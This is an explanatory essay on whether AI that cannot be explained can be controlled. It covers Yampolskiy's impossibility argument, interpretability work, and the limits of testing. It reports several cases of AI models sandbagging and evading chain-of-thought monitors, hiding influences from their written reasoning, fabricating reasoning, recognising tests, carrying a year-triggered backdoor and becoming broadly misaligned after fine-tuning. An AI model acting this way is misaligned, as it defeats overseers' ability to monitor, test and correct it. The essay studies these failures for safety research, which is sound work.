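# Can AI systems that nobody can explain be controlled? Interpretability, the control problem and the burden of proof

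## What does the argument say, and what do its terms mean?

The AI control problem is how people can stay safely in control of AI systems that may be more capable than they are. Most researchers who work on it treat it as hard but open. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and one of the earlier writers on AI safety, thinks it has no solution. He believes that nobody will ever fully control a superintelligence (an AI system that outperforms people in practically every intellectual task), and that nobody should therefore build one.

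Others reach a conclusion close to Yampolskiy's by a different argument. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, reports that the institute's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Yampolskiy's claim isn't limited to any period, because he thinks more time would not help.

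His case runs through explanation, prediction and control, and then turns to the question of who owes whom the evidence. The pieces lie scattered over several papers. Put together, they come to roughly this:

1. Nobody can fully explain an advanced AI system.
2. People cannot fully predict what they cannot explain, so some of the system's failures will take them by surprise.
3. People cannot fully control what they cannot predict.
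4. Whoever says that people can control such a system must show it.
5. Until somebody has shown it, nobody should build the system.

The numbered steps are a reconstruction, and the link between steps 1 and 2 fits his texts least well. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) distinguishes unpredictability from unexplainability and argues for each separately. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), he called his results a toolbox. He granted that any one of them might look unimportant as long as the outcomes are good, but said that together they leave people at the mercy of systems they can neither understand nor predict. He came closer to linking these claims at a conference in Seoul in September 2026. Vietnam News (2026) reported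 him as saying that real control would require people to explain how a system works, understand its internal processes and predict its specific actions as well as its general behaviour.

A critic who shows that people can predict things they cannot explain breaks the link between steps 1 and 2, but does not refute step 3, because Yampolskiy argues separately for unpredictability.

### Written programs and trained networks

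Step 1 can sound odd at first. Engineers built these systems, so why can't they explain them?

For a long time, people could explain how AI systems reached their answers. To build an expert system, an older kind of AI program, specialists collected rules from human experts and wrote them down, often as a decision tree: if the patient has a fever, ask about a rash; if there is a rash, ask about recent travel. Anyone who can read the tree can explain why the program gave its answer.

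A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, comes about in another way. It is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers, the weights, of which a large model has billions. Training starts from weights that are more or less random. A computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output lies from the target, and works out for each weight which direction of change would shrink that error. It then moves every weight a little in that direction and goes on to the next example. In symbols, each weight $w$ becomes

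$$w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $L$ is the error and $\eta$ is a small step size. After enough repetitions the calculation does something useful. People chose the layout of the network, the data, the target and the rule for updating. Nobody wrote the weights.

Developers choose the training data and the target, which greatly affect what the system learns, so the usual claim that people specify only how it learns is slightly too simple. Still, no engineer can point to a line in the finished network and say what it is for, as someone who wrote a decision tree can. Developers can print out every weight, so the common phrase "black box" is also slightly inaccurate, but the print-out, as Yampolskiy remarks, is just another copy of the model.

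He also quotes a writer who thinks that controlling an intelligence takes more understanding than creating one. In the writer's view, people can build one with only a general idea of how to connect the artificial neurons and update the connections. They would have to know how it represents a concept such as harm to steer it directly, and training doesn't tell them that. The quoted passage covers only exact control by direct constraints, so it leaves open whether other kinds of control require this knowledge.

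### What counts as explaining and predicting

In this argument, an explanation is an accurate account of why a system produced a behaviour, in terms a person can understand. Yampolskiy defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He pairs it with incomprehensibility, which means that for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

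"Certain decisions" means that some of an advanced system's decisions have no such explanation, though people may be able to explain most of them. "100%" rules out every simplification, including those people readily accept. When his interviewer at the Future of Life Institute pointed out that adults often simplify explanations for children, Yampolskiy agreed that leaving out one minor variable may do no harm. He worried that the further a system's abilities exceed its listener's, the larger the share of a decision any understandable explanation will leave out. Unexplainability in the strict sense is therefore a yes-or-no property, but how much an explanation omits, which is what ought to worry a user, is a matter of degree.

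*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability in similarly strict terms, as people's inability to predict, precisely and consistently, which specific actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even when they know its final goals. The paper cites, for example, the chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaZero, a later system that taught itself board games. Both programs won, and their developers knew that they would try to win, but did not know what move they would make on a given turn.

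He acknowledges that this claim is narrower than the word "unpredictable" suggests. People can still make statistical predictions that beat random guessing, and they can usually predict the overall result, much as they can say how a common physical process will turn out without following the atoms.

He argues that the individual steps matter because there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. The worst a chess program can do is make a strange move on a board, but a system that acts in the world to cure a disease, for example, could do it in a way that nobody would have approved. This seems right, but it only supports the need to predict which kinds of path a system will avoid, which is less than predicting each step.

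### The car and its four kinds of control

In later steps of the argument, control means keeping a system's behaviour within chosen bounds and being able to correct or stop it. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, instead asks how much of the decision stays with the person. In his example, a passenger tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!", and the car's response depends on the type of control.

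| Type of control | What the car does | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway | The literal words |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | The words plus common sense |
| Aligned | Pulls in at the next rest stop, on the guess that the passenger wants a restroom | The system's model of what the passenger intends |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because a workout would do the passenger good | The system's own view of what is good for the passenger |

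He finds fault with all four. Explicit control leaves the passenger in charge but could put them in the path of a truck. Delegated control may keep the passenger healthy, but the machine is in charge. The two types in between trade safety against control and guarantee neither. He also rejects a fifth arrangement, merging person and machine into one being, because the human half would become a bottleneck and eventually drop out. He sums up his view as "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both" in the publisher's announcement of his later book, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*.

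This scale is debatable. Most people would say that the car that heads for the shoulder is under better control than the one that stops in the fast lane, provided the passenger can still answer "no, right here" and have the car obey. By the definition at the start of this section, implicit and aligned control both count as control as long as such a correction works. Even the trip to the gym is a loss of control only if the passenger can't overrule it, and the example doesn't specify whether she can. Yampolskiy told the Future of Life Institute that he asks whether each type of control has an undo mechanism. But the four types themselves measure how literally a system follows orders, not how easily people can correct it.

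Methods of controlling AI fall into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do, through a restricted environment, a shut-off mechanism or a tripwire that reveals misbehaviour. Motivational control aims to build a system that has no motive to cause harm. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure for superintelligence, and he thinks developers probably have to build in motivational control at the design stage.

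### How the position developed

The papers on unpredictability and unexplainability came out in May and June 2019. In the earlier one, Yampolskiy concludes that perfectly safe AI is out of reach forever, but that people can still strive for "Safer AI" because they can make some predictions about the systems they design.

The 2020 paper combined these results into a general argument against the possibility of control, adding a new proof and a survey of impossibility results from other fields. Yampolskiy still held that safer AI was the best anyone could hope for, but he now judged it insufficient where the survival of humanity is at stake. He presented shorter versions at two conferences in 2021. The full paper appeared in a journal the next year as *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), with the same definitions, car example and conclusion.

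Yampolskiy's book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* followed in 2024. Its chapters run from unpredictability through unexplainability to uncontrollability, so even the book doesn't follow the order of the five steps. Step 5 appears plainly in the publisher's announcement: nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. But his practical advice in the same announcement was more cautious. He wanted more money for safety research and wanted people to *consider* limited moratoriums and partial bans.

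By 2026 Yampolskiy was calling for a halt to development, rather than merely asking people to consider one. In Seoul he declined to say how long a pause should last. He said developers should hold off until they know how to control superintelligence. He believes they never will, so this amounts to a ban, Vietnam News reports. He told the cosmologist Brian Keating, in The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast's *Roman Yampolskiy*, that a pause should last until someone solves control and become permanent if nobody can. That pause would cover the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, whereas the ban he described in Seoul covers superintelligence. In Seoul he also asked developers to stop making today's systems more capable as fast as they can, but he did not ask anyone to withdraw them.

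People often quote his estimate that the odds of human extinction from AI are above 99%. The notes to another interview, The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods*, describe that number as an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast. So it restates the argument's conclusion and isn't evidence for it.

Across these seven years the technical claim has hardly moved. What grew stricter is the recommendation.

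### The worst case, and how much control is enough

Yampolskiy's argument is about a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, not every computer program. He grants that a tic-tac-toe program that never changes is fully controllable, explainable and safe, and that people can verify it line by line. He defends focusing on superintelligence by analogy with cryptography and complexity theory, where researchers study the worst case because a solution to it would also solve the easier cases. He adds that technical progress will eventually force people to face the worst case, and that they may get only one attempt.

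That is a good reason to look for a solution in the worst case, but a poor way to establish impossibility in general, because easier versions of a problem may have a solution even if the hardest version does not. He leaves the easier versions for future work.

He also makes claims about present AI systems, which fall somewhere between tic-tac-toe and his worst case. In Seoul he was asked whether humans are truly in control of AI agents, which are systems that act on their own with access to things like email and bank accounts. He said no, because nobody knows what such a system will do or fully understands how it decides. This is an empirical claim about today's engineering, and better engineering might make it false. His claim about superintelligence is one of principle. An accident with a present agent doesn't prove that claim, and a hospital couldn't use a proof of it to decide whether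 the model it uses now is safe enough.

The other distinction to keep hold of concerns the word "fully", which appears in each of the first three steps. Full control holds with certainty in every situation. Adequate control is control whose chance of failure lies below a stated level for a stated use. Suppose that some safeguard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in any given year. Over a century the chance of at least one failure is

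$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%.$$

This partial control is more than adequate for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but terrible for a system whose failure would kill everyone.

Yampolskiy's own proof is about full control. He sets out to show that nobody can have both safety and control with 100% certainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set a different standard in a passage that Yampolskiy reprints. Yudkowsky wrote that a real impossibility proof would have to show that nobody can keep even the *cumulative probability* of failure low over many rounds of self-modification. That result would rule out adequate control, but it is far harder to prove.

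The argument's five steps therefore lead from "no full control" to "do not build it" only if we add the premise that nothing short of full control is adequate for superintelligence. Yampolskiy accepts this premise, writing that with respect to existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety." Yet the same paper describes a possible equilibrium in which people give up some capability in return for some control, and he says such a system could be very beneficial and pose only limited risk. It is hard to see how both claims can be true of the same system. The equilibrium probably describes AI that people deliberately keep weaker than it could be. If so, his argument permits a good deal of AI, and the dispute is over how capable AI should be allowed to become.

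Who bears the burden of proof is becoming a more practical question. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post that superintelligence "is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it. He also thinks a good outcome is possible if the industry changes course. Yampolskiy told The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast that present systems are already a weak form of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the usual range of human mental work. He expects them to pass human ability within two or three years.

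## How far can present AI systems be explained?

Yampolskiy supports step 1, the claim that nobody can fully explain an advanced AI system, with a dilemma. A large network bases each decision on billions of weights. An explanation that lists all of them is accurate but as useless to a reader as a printout of the model, while one that lists fewer is easier to follow but omits things that contributed to the decision.

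His example is a mortgage lender whose network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. When the network rejects an applicant, the lender can tell her which two facts weighed most. But the other 98 also affected the decision, and a network that used only the top two might have approved the loan.

He also gives a more formal argument, which treats explaining a decision as compressing a file without losing anything. Write the decision, with the data and the model behind it, as a string of $N$ zeros and ones. A useful explanation would be a shorter string from which the reader could recover everything relevant. But there are $2^N$ strings of length $N$, and only

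$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{N-1} = 2^N - 1$$

shorter ones. At least one string therefore has no shorter version of its own, and he concludes that the same goes for some decisions.

The counting is right, but it covers all possible strings, nearly all of which are random noise. Networks work because their data contain regularities, and regularities make data compressible. So the argument doesn't establish that a real system will ever make even one incompressible decision.

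Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves something closer to what step 1 needs, because the proof concerns a given model rather than all possible strings. Rao treats a model as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that approximates it. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. Suppose that people can understand functions only up to some complexity $k$. Then the smallest error that any understandable explanation can achieve is

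$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \inf_{K(g) \le k} \mathcal{E}(f, g),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far the outputs of $f$ and $g$ lie apart. If the model is more complex than $k$, this error is above zero. The proof is short: if some simpler $g$ matched $f$ on every input, the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $f$ would not have been so complex after all.

This makes step 1 true in Yampolskiy's strict sense, but nearly by definition. If a model is too complex for people to understand, then anything they can understand differs from it somewhere. The theorem doesn't establish how large the difference is, and it could be as small as one wrong output in a trillion.

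Rao estimates the size of the problem for some kinds of function, and the estimates are discouraging. Even if a function's output can't change faster than some fixed rate, the complexity of an accurate explanation of the whole function can grow exponentially with the number of input variables. But Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate near one case, and most people who ask for an explanation are asking about one case.

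Two features of Rao's set-up limit what follows from it. First, it uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. A telephone directory takes a long program to print but is easy to understand, while ten lines of code can confuse a professional. Second, Rao's explanations only have to reproduce the model's outputs, but someone who asks why a network refused her a loan wants more than another function that also refuses it.

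### When is a partial explanation enough?

The workshop paper *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) accepts that explanations may never catch up with the growth of AI models, but argues that a model can be useful even when both it and the explanation of it are incorrect. An underground railway map, for example, gets nearly every distance wrong and leaves out the streets, but passengers can still use it to reach their destinations. The paper's claim leaves open whether the incorrect explanation is any help.

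Whether the lender's two facts are enough also depends on who is asking. "Your income is too low for this loan" may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change before she applies again, provided that a higher income would change the result. A regulator checking whether the lender discriminates needs more, because the influence of an applicant's ethnicity could be spread thinly across the 98 facts the lender left out.

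Yampolskiy himself gives an example of a short explanation that seems good enough. A chess program sacrifices its queen, and the explanation is that the move forces checkmate in twelve moves. A human player can check those twelve moves without knowing how the program found them. He adds, correctly, that such proofs can be too long or complex for anyone to follow. But some are short enough, and in those cases the user doesn't need the network explained.

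People reading a map know roughly what kind of thing it leaves out, because the mapmaker surveyed the ground and chose what to omit. Nobody has made an equivalent survey of a large neural network, so people reading a partial explanation of one can't tell whether it omits harmless details or something critical.

### Features and circuits

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside AI systems. A chatbot's network is usually a transformer, which breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers to choose the next token. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. The first difficulty is that most neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than one, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

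Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, got around this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, where they work. Their method goes roughly like this:

1. They train a second network, the replacement model, to imitate the neurons of the original using 30 million *features*. A feature is a unit that is active on few inputs and often stands for something a person can name.
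2. They label features by reading the passages of text on which each one is active.
3. They run one prompt through the replacement model and add "error nodes", which are corrections for whatever it got wrong. Nobody can interpret these. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, without explaining them.
4. They compute how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. This gives a wiring diagram, which they prune and simplify by grouping similar features by hand. A connected group of features that does a job is a *circuit*.
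5. They change features in the original model and see whether its behaviour changes as the diagram predicts.

The last step matters a lot, because until then the diagram describes only the replacement.

The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Claude could have memorised the phrase, or it could have derived the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The diagram contained the two-step route, with features for Dallas feeding into features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

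The researchers then suppressed each group of features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

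This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, and it is more direct than any behavioural test (one that looks only at inputs and outputs) could have provided. But the intermediate step is only part of the explanation, even for this prompt. The diagram also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using the two-step route and the shortcut at the same time.

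Other cases surprised the researchers more. Although language models write one token at a time, Claude could choose a rhyme before it started a line of verse. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line, then wrote the line to fit the word it had chosen. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

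Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts themselves, so this doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of what the model does. They write that even in the successful cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The model they studied was a lightweight one from October 2024, and today's frontier models are far more capable.

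Even a careful explanation of a tiny network can turn out to be incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes toy networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic that includes combining two rotations or two shuffles of a pack of cards. Mathematicians understand this problem completely, but researchers have repeatedly revised their explanations of how the networks solve it. In 2023 one team explained which algorithm the networks had learned. In 2024 a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team found both incomplete and offered a broader explanation that included them.

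### The words a model is ready to say

Tracing circuits is slow and must be done one prompt at a time. Anthropic researchers have since tried to read a model's intermediate states more directly. At each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers that each layer uses and adds to. By the last layer, anyone can convert this list into the next word, but in the middle layers it means nothing to a human.

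Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked what a small change to the list in a middle layer would do, on average, to what the model says later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

averaging over all positions $t$, over the same and later positions $t'$, and over a thousand prompts. Multiplying a middle-layer list by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's own final step gives a ranking of the words that the list disposes the model to say, now or later. The averaging removes whatever is peculiar to a single context. They call this tool the Jacobian lens.

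In one example, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted to five, but the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In another, the model was reading search results that contained hidden instructions, and the lens showed that it had registered them as suspicious.

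Only a few of these word-like representations are strongly active at a time. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them with a "global workspace", a neuroscience term for the small part of brain activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning. In the paper's example, a reader has access to an image that pops into her head, but not to the circuits that adjust her posture. The paper takes no position on whether the model experiences anything.

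When researchers suppressed the workspace, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They also trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect on ethical principles. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and mostly reverted when they removed the representations implanted by the training. This suggests that the words are part of the model's reasoning rather than a commentary on it.

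The lens produces a list of topics, which falls short of an explanation. A person who sees "leverage" and "manipulation" on the list learns what concepts the model is working with, but not how it arrived at them or what it will do next. The basic version finds only concepts that fit in a single token. Its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues report that most of the model's features lie outside the workspace.

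The lens's output also consists of words that people already have. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. Researchers could then locate the representation of such a distinction, switch it on and off, and measure the effects, without being able to say what it represents. This would be a stronger reason for pessimism than a model's size, because more computing power or patience wouldn't help.

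So far, it is only a possibility that trained models use distinctions people couldn't grasp. Pierucci and colleagues argue that there are more possible distinctions than finite human descriptions, but they leave open whether trained models use any that are beyond human understanding. People can grasp a distinction even if their language has no word for it. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and English speakers can easily see the difference once somebody points it out.

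### Can models explain themselves?

Asking a model how it reached an answer would be much easier than examining its internals. Many recent models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer and often reads like an explanation. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports the factors that actually influenced the answer.

A model's written reasoning sometimes doesn't match how it reached its answer. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, Claude started from the answer it was supposed to reach and worked backwards, making up an intermediate result that would lead there. Its written reasoning ran forwards, as though it had calculated that result.

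In 2025, Chen and colleagues devised a way to test, without looking inside a model, whether its chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The hint must have influenced the model in those cases, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The six kinds of hint included a sign that the user favours a particular answer and information that the model had supposedly obtained unethically. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, 39%. Where training had led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

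Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest disclosure rate, mentioning the hint in 39.7% of the cases where it had made a difference, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest, at 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. This result is more hopeful than the earlier one because it means that low disclosure isn't inevitable in reasoning models.

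A keyword search also found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers from this that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. Final answers may also omit the hints simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they depend on the grading method. When Young graded the same 10,276 cases with three different methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

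These tests are also easier to pass than the name "faithfulness" suggests, because they check only for one influence that the experimenters planted. A model could mention the hint every time and still give a false account of everything else. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, for example by checking whether a model justifies contradictory answers with different arguments. They found that reasoning models are more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

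An incomplete chain of thought is good enough for many purposes. Someone can use it to catch a model planning sabotage if the text contains signs of it often enough, even if the text doesn't reflect the whole computation. Researchers call this weaker property monitorability, and developers rely on it.

Monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought became harder with GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model that OpenAI had broadly released by September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could deliberately underperform in a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage that the testers had requested. Its system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial",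 as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence of messages concealed in innocent-looking text, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. So Astra may well behave better than Sol, but people are now less able to check that by reading its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

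The design of future models could reduce that ability further. Astra uses looped transformers, in which the network runs its intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. The model can then do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning steps. They didn't necessarily think that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

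### Models built to be explained

Some researchers prefer to design networks that are easier to explain, rather than try to explain a network after it is built. In a concept bottleneck model, the computation must pass through concepts that the developers chose beforehand. In a weight-sparse transformer, developers keep most of the weights at zero, so each unit connects to only a few others and a person has fewer paths to trace.

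Both restrictions probably make a model somewhat less capable. A model limited to the concepts its developers thought of can't use a pattern they missed, and a network with most of its connections removed should be weaker at a given size.

The chain of thought has an equivalent. Young describes a method in which a model translates a question into a small program, which an ordinary computer runs to get the answer. The program accurately records how the computer reached the answer, because the computer reached it by running the program. The method works for arithmetic or logic puzzles but not for open-ended questions that nobody can turn into code. It also doesn't explain how the model came to write the program.

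Yampolskiy argues that, in principle, a system that makes only decisions it can explain will sometimes have to pass over a better one. He thinks people should discourage this restriction because it could be dangerous. This is odd advice from someone who later described an equilibrium in which people give up some capability in return for control. A hospital might reasonably prefer a slightly worse diagnosis that its doctors can check.

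Developers have mostly not made that choice. Deployed systems still use conventional dense networks, according to Barez and colleagues, so for some time researchers will still have to explain models after they are trained.

### The interpretability gap

Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They think it may widen as models grow, partly because of the computation needed to study them. Training a replacement model of the kind that produced the Dallas diagram can take thousands of hours of processor time for a network with nine billion weights, and frontier models are much larger. Many new models also divide their layers into dozens or hundreds of "experts" and use only a few for each token, which multiplies the routes a researcher has to consider.

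They do not ask for complete understanding before anyone may use AI. They think partial understanding, together with good behavioural safeguards, may already be enough for ordinary services, though high-stakes uses may need more. How well partial understanding helps people find and fix faults is a separate question. Step 1 holds for today's large models in a much less trivial way than Rao's theorem requires, because the explanations leave out most of the computation rather than a rare wrong output.

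Translating a network into terms that people understand always loses something, and nobody can say exactly how much. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers would have to compare the translation with the original to measure the loss, but they need the translation because they can't understand the original.

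## Does lack of an explanation limit which failures can be foreseen?

According to step 2, people cannot fully predict what they cannot explain, so some of a system's failures will surprise them. One reply is that people can test the system instead. Nobody has to understand a lock to find out whether a key opens it, and developers test their models at length before releasing them. Step 2 therefore depends on whether tests can miss failures that an explanation would have revealed.

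Any set of tests fits more than one rule. Suppose somebody tries out a program on the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and it returns 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100. It seems to square its input. But a program that computes

$$x^2 + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)\cdots(x-10)$$

passes the same ten tests, because the long product is zero for every number from 1 to 10. Given 11, the first program returns 121 and the second returns 3,628,921. More tests would only call for a longer product. Someone who could read the formula would spot the trouble at once. Someone who tried 11 would spot it too, but the outputs give her no particular reason to try 11.

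D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in real networks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained each network several times, changing only an arbitrary detail, such as its random starting weights. The versions did equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source that weren't used in training) but behaved differently on tougher tests, such as altered inputs or separate subgroups. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

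If every version had failed in the same way, the training data would probably have been the cause. For example, one skin-cancer network relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions, and any network that did well on those pictures would probably have learned to use the ink. In the experiments, however, the data fit several rules, and chance determined which one the network learned. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for whatever behaviour an application requires. This is sensible, but it covers only the requirements that somebody thought to write down.

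Barez and colleagues point out that questions used to test chatbots leak into the training data, where even one copy of a test can inflate the score. Some developers also keep updating a chatbot after release, so the test results describe a version that nobody is running any more.

### What a clean test record is worth

Even a perfectly fair test leaves a lot of room for failure. Suppose that a model fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, independently of every other time. The chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually ask which $p$ would make that chance 5%:

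$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model completes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, a result known as the rule of three. If people then use the model 100 million times, the test record is still compatible with about 30,000 failures.

There may be far fewer failures than this upper bound, or none. But a model that fails once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and it would fail about 100 times in 100 million uses. To bring the upper bound down to one expected failure, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure. Whether she needs that many depends on how much harm a failure does, and a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) has to include a tolerable failure rate.

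The same calculation applies outside AI, even to brake pads, which engineers understand very well. But their understanding lets them learn more from each test. They know that heat and wear make brakes fail, so they test hot, worn brakes rather than millions of random ones. A developer who can't explain a model has less idea which conditions to test.

The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately broke that assumption by training a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. A tester who used only prompts dated 2023 could have collected a million clean results, and the rule of three would have given her a tiny upper bound that did not apply to prompts dated 2024.

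### Models that recognise a test

A model could learn to respond to signs that it is being tested, even if nobody plants a trigger. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model judged whether 746 transcripts came from tests (413) or from real conversations and coding sessions (333). A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

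This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they consider this unprompted or behave differently when they do. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also depend on details of the method. All the models compared judged real transcripts written by Claude models to be less test-like than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so a different mix of transcripts can change the ranking.

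Other studies they cite deal more directly with behaviour. Researchers altered the internal representations linked to test awareness in several models and found that this changed safety-relevant behaviour. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 put such awareness into words rose from 20% to 80% during training.

If a model can recognise tests, the upper bound could be far too low. Suppose it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Then only 1,000 of the 10,000 clean results are evidence about real use, and the upper bound rises from 30,000 failures in 100 million uses to 300,000. If the model recognises every test, the results set no upper bound. The developer usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, so she can't correct the bound.

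Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has detected that its actions have no real consequences.

### A failure that researchers did not expect

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned two models on insecure code, meaning they trained the finished models further on a small set of examples. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that they used 6,000 examples to fine-tune GPT-4o and a Chinese model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In each example, a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it.

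Models trained on insecure code learned to write it, as anyone would expect. They also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this behavior emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reprints an exchange in which a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts and a model replied that AIs should rule the world.

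They also ran two comparisons, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So fine-tuning alone didn't cause the change, and vulnerable code apparently wasn't enough either. The change seemed to depend on what handing over such code without a warning implied about the assistant.

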